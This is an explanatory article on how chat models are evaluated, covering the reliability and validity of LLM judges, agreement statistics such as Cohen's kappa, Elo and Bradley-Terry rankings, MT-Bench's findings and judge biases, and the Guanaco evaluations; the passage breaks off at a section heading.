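# Reliability of Automated Benchmarks and LLM Judges for Evaluating Chat Models

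## How chat models are evaluated and what makes a score trustworthy

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers turn an LLM into a chat model by training it further to answer requests in conversation. Evaluating a chat model means giving it a set of requests and scoring its answers, usually to find out whether it is better than another model. Developers use the scores to decide which version to release, and researchers use them to decide whether a new training method worked.

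There are four common ways to score a chat model's answers. A program can check them against a key, a person can judge them, members of the public can vote between two of them, or another language model can grade them. These methods often rank models differently. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

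### Why a chat answer is hard to score

Much of what people ask a chat model has no single right answer. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. A program can check the answers to some requests for information, but a request for advice or a cover letter has too many acceptable answers to list in advance.

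*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange with both kinds of request. The first question comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and asks what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The correct option is (A), the money supply will increase. The follow-up is "How does it affect my daily life? Give 3 examples." One good answer might discuss mortgages, savings and jobs, while another might discuss rents, pensions and import prices in almost entirely different words. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by the words it shares with a reference text, and Zheng and colleagues consider them ineffective for open questions.

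The same model also gives different answers when asked the same question again. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Engineers can turn down the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the draw is, until the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services do not return the same output every time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, attributes this partly to batching, in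 which the provider's machines process many requests together, which can alter the result for each. Any one answer is therefore a sample from the answers the model could have given, and a score based on single answers depends partly on chance.

### One exchange, four methods

**A fixed-answer benchmark** covers only the opening question. A program compares the model's letter with the key, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. This is cheap and doesn't depend on a grader's taste. The evaluator still needs a rule for replies that give the right answer in a full sentence without the letter. Models may also have seen the questions during training, which inflates the score. The larger problem is that the benchmark leaves out the follow-up about daily life. The Network's guide warns that a decision to automate creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score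 instead of what the evaluator wanted to know.

**Hand review** can cover the follow-up and reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A researcher fixes a set of prompts, collects each model's answers and has people read them. In the printed exchange, LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, replied with a list that states three times that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, which its developers had trained on conversations, wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost any reader would prefer Vicuna's answer. A reader who knows some economics would also notice that it gets interest rates backwards. It warns that mortgage and loan rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but such purchases raise bond prices and tend to push rates down.

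Evaluating a chat model by reading its answers is slow, and the result depends on who reads them. The informal version is called vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, define it as adapting both the prompts evaluators try and their criteria for judging the answers. A programmer might try a bug from last week's work and look for code that is ready to ship, while a novice with the same bug looks for a clear explanation. They may prefer different models, and both may be right about which one suits them.

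**Blind public votes** come from anyone who visits a site, rather than from chosen readers. The best-known system is Arena, which opened as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Chatbot Arena* that they built it because a program to grade open-ended answers is very difficult to write, so people typically have to compare the answers instead. A visitor types a prompt, such as the question about bonds and daily life, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that visitors cast once they know the names do not count towards the rankings. Visitors choose the prompts, which keeps them close to real use, but nobody checks whether voters know the subject they are asking about.

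**An LLM judge** is a language model that grades other models' answers. The evaluator's program pastes the question and the answer into a prompt, adds grading instructions, and reads the verdict out of the reply. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three set-ups:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to one question and picks the better or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows quickly: 10 models make 45 pairs and 50 models make 1,225.
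- In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score on a scale. This needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift if the evaluator changes the judge model.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a model solution, which helps most where there is a correct result, as in mathematics.

Evaluators can also supply a rubric, which states what an answer must contain to earn each score. For the bond question, a rubric might require three distinct examples and a correct statement about interest rates.

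Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the exchange. It rightly preferred Vicuna's answer, as most people would, but it also called that answer "relevant and accurate", even though the answer got the direction of interest rates wrong. A reference answer with the correct direction would at least have given the judge something to check against.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what the evaluator wants to measure.

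An LLM judge can have a high test-retest score, meaning that it agrees with its own earlier verdicts, and still have severe position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) illustrates this with a judge that always picks the first answer. If it sees the same 100 pairs twice in the same order, it returns the same 100 verdicts, but those verdicts don't measure the quality of the answers. Model X wins every comparison if it always comes first, and about half of them if a coin toss decides the order, regardless of how good it is.

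*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to LLM judges, linking reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so using more prompts or repeating runs averages much of it away. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it and makes the wrong score look more precise.

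An evaluator can check reliability by running the test again. Validity is harder to check because nobody can observe "helpfulness" directly and compare the score with it. The usual approach is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, and the Network's guide recommends doing so on a representative sample. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity, and they object that it is only as good as the human ratings. If the people had vague instructions or lacked the expertise, matching them proves little, because the judge and the people may both have missed the same error, such as Vicuna's mistake about interest rates.

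Whether a score is trustworthy also depends on coverage, or content validity, which is whether the test includes all the relevant parts of what it is meant to measure. MMLU may be a fair test of academic knowledge, but as a measure of how useful a chat model is, it leaves out most of what users ask for.

A more direct check is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it must change when a small edit does. For example, turning the numbered list in Vicuna's answer into plain paragraphs should make no difference to a judge of accuracy, but changing "go up" to "go down" in the passage on interest rates should change its verdict. The judge that always picks the first answer meets the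 first condition but fails the second.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two raters is to measure their agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Some agreement would occur even if neither rater looked at the answers, just as two people tossing coins agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

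kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and its denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters compare answers A and B in 100 pairs, agree on 85, and each pick A half the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would pick B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

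Now suppose each rater picks A 80% of the time, perhaps because a much stronger model wrote the A answers. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. The raters still agree on 85 pairs, but chance would account for more of that agreement.

If a person happens to prefer the first answer in 80% of pairs, the judge that always picks the first answer will agree with them 80% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

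Kappa also depends on how many verdicts raters can choose from, because that changes how much agreement is expected by chance. A study that allows ties and one that forces a choice can therefore report different kappas for equally careful raters. A common rule of thumb labels kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but no evidence supports those cutoffs. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so two raters who share a bias can still get a high kappa.

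### Turning votes into a ranking

Pairwise comparisons, whether voters or a judge made them, give each model a win rate against each rival it met. To combine these into one list, Arena first borrowed the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings (the model's own minus its rival's) predicts how often the model will win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

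| Rating gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. A lead of 10 points, which may separate neighbours on a leaderboard, means it should win about 51 votes in 100. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. Readers therefore cannot compare ratings from different leaderboards.

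In the chess version, ratings change after every game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected win rate), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the change. With K at 32, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elo Uncovered* that Elo ratings are difficult to apply to language models because the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and win one vote each. After the first vote, the winner has 1,016 and the loser 984. The loser then wins the second vote, gains slightly more than 16 points because this counts as a mild upset, and finishes about 3 points ahead. If the order were reversed, the other model would finish ahead. This is tolerable for chess players, who improve and decline,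 so recent games should count for more, but a finished model does not change.

Arena therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced the change in a December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The model uses the same win-rate formula but takes all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make those votes most probable. The order of the votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting gap between their ratings is about 70 points. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, the model puts A about 141 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of their meetings, even if the two have never met.

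That prediction assumes that preferences line up on one scale. Voters could in principle prefer A's code to B's, B's prose to C's, and C's manner to A's, and a single column of ratings can't represent such a cycle. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena waits for a model's rating to stabilize before publishing it, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

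### Checkpoints

A Bradley-Terry rating assumes that the model behind a name stays the same. Companies can change models on their own servers without notice, as LMSYS acknowledged, so the group tried to rate specific dated versions. A name is even less specific during development, because training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Developers periodically save a copy, called a checkpoint, which is a complete model they can load, chat with, score, or train further.

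A training run of 20,000 steps that saves the model every 1,000 steps leaves 20 checkpoints, whose answers and test scores differ slightly. The last is not always the best, because further training can improve one ability and damage another. The developer has to pick one, and evaluation scores are an obvious way to choose. Developers may also train several variants with different data or settings and choose among those. Arena lets them enter multiple unreleased variants under anonymous labels and gives them the results privately. A published score may therefore belong to a model the developer picked for its high score, in a comparison outsiders never saw. The more candidates the developer compared, the more likely it is that the chosen model scored well partly by luck.

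## MT-Bench: the first large test of a model as judge

A developer with 20 checkpoints can't easily pay people to read every answer they produce. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could judge the answers instead. They wrote a set of questions called MT-Bench (MT stands for "multi-turn"), collected answers from six models, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers still cite that figure to justify using an LLM judge, but it depends heavily on which comparisons one counts.

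### The questions and the labellers

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand, aiming to make them hard enough to separate good models from weaker ones. Every question has two turns, a request and then a follow-up that usually builds on the model's first answer. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A mathematics question asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, which is 0. Its follow-up asks which x makes the expression equal 0, so a model that answered the first part correctly already has the answer.

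The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They ranged from the best commercial systems of the day to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Six models make 15 pairs, so the 80 questions gave 1,200 pairs of answers for each turn. GPT-4 compared all of them.

The researchers also recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who cast about 3,000 votes and were paid $20 for judging 20 questions. Their instructions, much like GPT-4's prompt, were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. They could skip up to five questions and were asked to declare ties sparingly. Zheng and colleagues call them "expert-level" because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but the software assigned questions at random, so the labellers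 were not specialists in every subject they judged.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeller give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it once without the comparisons that either GPT-4 or the labeller called a tie, and once with ties included. The second calculation also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers.

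| Comparisons counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out, first turn | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties left out, second turn | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Ties counted, first turn | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties counted, second turn | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The famous figure comes from the upper half of the table, which leaves out ties. This removes the 36% of first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people in which at least one side did not pick a winner, so agreement looks higher. With ties counted, GPT-4 and a person gave different verdicts on a third of the questions.

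Agreement drops from 85% to 66% partly because judges are less likely to agree by chance when there are three possible verdicts instead of two. If the random-judge column is taken as the chance level, kappa between GPT-4 and people on the first turn is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Between two people, it is 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them. Including ties therefore lowers agreement even after correcting for chance. *Reliability without Validity* later tested newer judges on MT-Bench data and found an even wider gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement.

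LMSYS (2023) released the labellers' votes that July, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) used them to show that the labellers often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters, was 0.478, far below the 0.8 that researchers usually ask for. Alpha between GPT-4 and people was 0.396, which would put GPT-4 below the human level, contrary to the original result. However, raw agreement was 83% among people and 67% between GPT-4 and people. The 83% is close to the original figure without ties and the 67% is close to the original figure with them, so the comparison may not be like for like.

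GPT-4's lead over people, 85% against 81%, also comes partly from how the researchers counted agreement. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a question. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people and scores two thirds, even though its judgement is no better than that of the people who voted A. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out and proposed a ceiling, which is how often a labeller agrees with the majority of labellers. On the first turn that ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 fell 5 points short without ties and 15 points short with them. The ceiling is inflated because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority.

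Whenever a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's written verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to switch to GPT-4's choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but a fluent explanation may also have swayed labellers who were unsure. The votes are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues don't state whether the agreement figures use votes from before or after any changes.

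The researchers repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes from Arena, where the public chose the prompts. GPT-4 agreed with those voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included, so the result did not depend on the 80 questions or on graduate students.

### Close pairs of models

All these averages mix easy comparisons with hard ones. Nearly anyone can tell GPT-4's answers from those of LLaMA-13B, which were often rambling or repetitive. When Zheng and colleagues broke the results down by pair of models, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the pairs whose win rates differed most. These figures exclude ties, so random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time.

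Developers mostly use evaluations to compare similar models, such as two checkpoints from one training run, so the 70% figure is the one that applies to them. The harm done by 30% disagreement depends on whether the disagreements are random. Suppose people prefer a new model's answer in 55 of 100 pairs and the old model's in 45. If the judge agrees with people on 70% of each group, it will give the new model about 52 wins. That shrinks the new model's lead from 10 wins to about 4, and the developer will need many more prompts to detect it.

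Now suppose the judge favors something the old model does more often, such as writing long answers. It might agree with people on only 33 of the 55 pairs that the new model won, and on 37 of the 45 that the old model won. Overall agreement is again 70%, but the judge gives the new model only 33 + 8 = 41 wins, so the developer wrongly keeps the old model. More prompts wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

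The same caution applies to the finding that the win rates GPT-4 gave the six models closely followed those people gave them. Averaging over many questions removes much of the random disagreement, and most of the six models were far apart in quality. A judge could rank them correctly and still be unable to rank two versions of Vicuna.

### Order, padding and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by asking GPT-3.5 each first-turn question twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. In 30% it chose whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because it favoured the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose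 to 56%.

GPT-4's written reasons also changed with the order of the answers. Asked to compare two answers on business etiquette in Japan, it praised whichever it saw first as "more detailed" and covering "a wider range of topics". Either explanation would probably have convinced a reader who saw only that one. The standard prompt told the judge to avoid position bias, but this hardly helped. GPT-4 was consistent on 52 of the 80 pairs with that prompt, and on 50 with a shorter prompt that left out the warning and the request for an explanation.

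The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict after a swap of the answers' order in 98.8% of cases. This fell to 67.5% for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were much closer in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of the mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42% of the writing questions and 36% of the humanities questions.

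To correct for position bias, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the answers swapped, counting a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. An alternative that needs only one run per comparison is to assign the order at random, so that over many comparisons the bias helps each model equally. Swapping removes wins due purely to position, but it doesn't reveal which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. In the Arena data, when the judge and the voter both picked a winner, Claude-v1 agreed with voters 84% of the time and GPT-4 87%. But such cases made up only 48% of the comparisons for Claude-v1, against 63% for GPT-4. With ties counted, agreement was 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4. Reporting only the figure without ties can therefore make a badly position-biased judge look nearly as good as a more consistent one.

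Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same, so the judge became more reliable with no visible gain in validity. The longer prompt also cost four times as much, and they left the examples out of their main experiments.

The MT-Bench paper tested for length bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the reworded items were placed in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. GPT-4 did well, but the padding was crude. Few real answers repeat themselves item by item, and the test didn't measure whether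 GPT-4 favors answers lengthened by extra examples or needless background.

The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether self-preference was real, because it is difficult to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

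### Judging answers to mathematics problems

GPT-4 made more serious mistakes when grading answers that were simply right or wrong. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. The two models answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 worked through the purchase, wrote that $100 + $90 + $90 = $295, and declared the second answer correct. When the researchers gave it the same problem without the models' answers, it got $280.

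"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4's grading of mathematics on ten questions. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B answered each question, and GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 trials. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When the prompt also told it to solve the problem itself before grading, failures fell to 6, but it sometimes copied an error from one of the answers into its own solution. For example, when grading answers to how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, it copied one model's wrong count of 20 and rejected the correct answer, 19.

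The researchers' best method separated solving the problem from judging the answers. GPT-4 first solved the problem in a prompt that contained no other answers, and the researchers then pasted its solution into the judging prompt as a reference. With this method, GPT-4 failed in 3 of 20 trials. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the cause of the failures seems clear enough, since the same model graded far better once it had its own independent solution to refer to.

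The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and GPT-4 couldn't solve all of MT-Bench. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), an announcement of the model behind the company's chatbot Pi, reported that nearly 25% of the reasoning, mathematics and coding questions had wrong reference answers or flawed premises. The company had an interest in this finding, because correcting the questions brought its model's result closer to its results on other tests. But Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, also found errors when they checked the 40 reasoning and mathematics prompts by hand, with GPT-4's reference answers to 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a sign error, the reference gives the area as 0 and states that the three points lie on a line, so a judge that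 trusts it will mark down any model that gives the correct answer, 3.

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how such references affect a judge. They combined corrected MT-Bench questions with 160 new ones on business and finance, and had three analysts mark each of 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. Agreement between the analysts and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, depended on whether GPT-4o could answer the question itself. The table gives this agreement as kappa.

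| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own reference helped a lot on questions the model could answer. On the others it did not help and may have hurt, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is real. A correct reference from a person nearly closed the gap. Whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it, because GPT-4o's own answers did almost as well as human ones after people had checked them. So an evaluator can have a model draft the answer key if a person checks it.

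The faulty references might also have affected the original agreement figures. Zheng and colleagues let their labellers see a reference solution for some questions, including those on mathematics and reasoning. If GPT-4 wrote these solutions, an error in one could have misled both the labellers and GPT-4 in the same way, which would raise agreement and lower accuracy.

### Judging the second turn

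A follow-up such as "Rewrite your previous response" refers to a different text for each model, because their first answers differ. To compare two models on the second turn, a judge has to keep track of two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried putting each turn in a separate prompt, and found that GPT-4 mixed up which model had written what.

In the paper's example, the user first asks for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then asks for "a concrete plan for your second example." One model's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it wrote a plan for that painting. The other model's second example was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 mistook the *Mona Lisa* for both models' second example and marked the Dalí plan as off topic, although that model had done what the user asked.

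The researchers therefore put both models' full conversations in a single prompt, one after the other, and told the judge to focus on the second question. This greatly reduced the confusion, and GPT-4 agreed with people as often on the second turn as on the first. In single-answer grading, the judge also reads a full conversation, but only one, and scores its last answer.

MT-Bench conversations are very short, at only two turns, and the follow-up question is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on the model's first answer. A real user would react to that answer, and testing how a model handles such reactions requires a different kind of test.

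### MT-Bench and MMLU compared

A published MT-Bench score normally comes from single-answer grading, which requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. GPT-4 gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the average over 160 answers, two for each question. To justify this method, Zheng and colleagues converted the scores into pairwise verdicts, with the higher score winning. On the first turn, these verdicts agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, the same rate as GPT-4's direct comparisons. When ties were included, the rate was 60%, compared with 66% for direct comparisons.

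They then scored several models on both MT-Bench and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The Vicuna models all started from LLaMA and differed in size and in the conversations used for chat training. In the model names, 7B and 13B mean 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, full set | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, full set | 6.00 | 47.1 |
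| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, small selected set | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 2.74 | 35.2 |

The selected set contained about 3,000 conversations and 4.8 million tokens, while the full set had 370 million tokens. Vicuna-7B scored 5.95 on MT-Bench when trained on the selected set and 6.00 when trained on the full set. That is a total difference of 8 points over 160 answers, which could easily be chance with so few questions. On MMLU, the same two models scored 37.3 and 47.1, so an evaluator who looked only at MT-Bench would miss a ten-point gap in academic knowledge.

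MMLU has the opposite weakness. LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B score almost the same on it, 47.0 and 47.1, although Vicuna-7B can hold a conversation and LLaMA-13B mostly can't. MT-Bench puts them more than three points apart. MT-Bench also rates LLaMA-13B slightly below LLaMA-7B, even though the larger model scores 12 points higher on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues concluded that no single benchmark can determine a model's quality, and recommended using both kinds.

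The high score of the model trained on the small selected set calls for some caution. The researchers built the set from conversations in which GPT-4 had written at least three of the replies, and GPT-4 then did the grading. They said the model had quickly learned a style preferred by GPT-4, "or approximately human", but no labellers voted on these versions of Vicuna, so it isn't clear whether the score reflects what people like or what GPT-4 likes. Another awkward result is that the version trained only on the first turn of each conversation scored 6.04, as high as the version trained on whole conversations, even though the benchmark was designed to test multi-turn ability.

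### How researchers regard MT-Bench now

In June 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added MT-Bench scores to the public leaderboard, beside MMLU scores and the ratings from Arena votes. The three measures did not always rank models the same way. In the copy of the table on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and data, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were nearly level on MT-Bench, at 7.94 and 7.90. But Claude-v1's Arena rating was 48 points higher, which predicts that it would beat GPT-3.5 about 57% of the time, and it also scored higher on MMLU. Within weeks of MT-Bench's release, it was already hard to tell good models apart by their scores on it.

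By 2025, researchers treated MT-Bench mainly as a starting point for later work. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it a "foundational" benchmark for checking judges against people. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training chat models, Lambert lists it among the standard tests of 2022 and 2023, when developers were mostly working on basic knowledge and chat style. He says every generation of benchmarks eventually saturates.

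A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores differ by no more than the measurement error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures this with the index exp(−R²), where R is the range of the top five models' scores relative to the uncertainty in those scores. If the top five are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found an R of 1.23 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, which gives a low index of 0.22. Math-500, an older mathematics test, had an index of 0.92.

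GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in the original paper, which left little room for better models to score higher. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced a successor called Arena-Hard, compared how well the two benchmarks could tell apart 20 leading models from April 2024. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs with confidence, against 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has more questions, 500 difficult prompts taken from real users, but a run with a model as judge still costs only about $20, according to the paper's published version.

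Whether MT-Bench is saturated depends on which models are compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench*, a database entry covering GPT-4's scores for 34 older chat models, lists the benchmark as not saturated for that group. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, wrote that by 2026 the top commercial models cluster above 9.0 and the differences between them are mostly noise from the judge, while scores between 7 and 8.5 can still distinguish smaller models. A vendor's web page is weak evidence for exact numbers, but the pattern fits the earlier results. The work of Krumdick and colleagues gives another reason to be cautious about scores for the top models, because a judge is least reliable on questions it can't answer itself. The original GPT-4 is much weaker than those models, but an evaluator who replaces it as judge can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

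The agreement figure has stayed in use longer than the benchmark. *RouterWorld* (2026), a study of how to direct each request to a suitable model, cites the result of over 80% as consistent with its own judge's performance. That judge agreed with the majority of six annotators on 92% of 150 items, but most of the items had unambiguous answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Zheng and colleagues got their figure mostly from open-ended questions, with ties removed, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge checks numbers, and the 150 items are better evidence.

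## Guanaco: the same 80 prompts scored by GPT-4, crowd workers and the authors

The six models in the MT-Bench study differed in size, maker and training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), published a few weeks earlier, reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained the same base models on several datasets, then evaluated the results with a multiple-choice test, a GPT-4 judge, paid crowd workers and their own reading of the responses. QLoRA is a method for training a large model on a single graphics card by compressing its weights and adjusting only a small number of added ones.

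Their best models were the Guanaco family, versions of LLaMA with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. All four were trained on about 9,200 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations whose rules forbade contributors to use GPT models. The headline result was that Guanaco-65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, but that figure comes from one judge and 80 prompts, and other results in the paper give good reasons to doubt it.

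### The prompts and the scoring

The prompts come from *Vicuna*, LMSYS's March 2023 announcement of the Vicuna model, and are a different set from MT-Bench's 80 questions. GPT-4 wrote ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). LMSYS then had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B's answer to each prompt with another model's and score both out of ten. Vicuna totalled 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics.

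Reporting a model's score as a percentage of a rival's makes the two look closer than they are. GPT-4 scored Vicuna below ChatGPT on 55% of the prompts, yet Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. Vicuna's total also depended on which rival GPT-4 scored alongside it. It got 638 points next to ChatGPT and 704 next to Alpaca, a weaker model, a difference of 0.8 points per answer for what seem to be the same 80 answers.

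Dettmers and colleagues kept the prompts and the ten-point scale, but showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset its position bias. Vicuna-13B scored 91.2% of ChatGPT's total in one order and 98.7% in the other. Guanaco-65B scored 96.7% and 101.9%, which put it behind ChatGPT in one order and ahead in the other.

GPT-4 also made pairwise comparisons, with ties allowed. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, two crowd workers scored each answer against ChatGPT's, and three judged each pairwise comparison. The paper recommends the pairwise results because an 8 out of 10 may not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

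The researchers used Elo ratings to rank the systems from these verdicts, starting each system at 1,000 and setting K to 32. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, they repeated the calculation with 10,000 random orderings and averaged the results. The paper gives a margin of ±1 point for the ratings based on GPT-4's verdicts, but this covers only the variation between orderings, not the much larger uncertainty from using just 80 prompts.

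### MMLU against the 80 prompts

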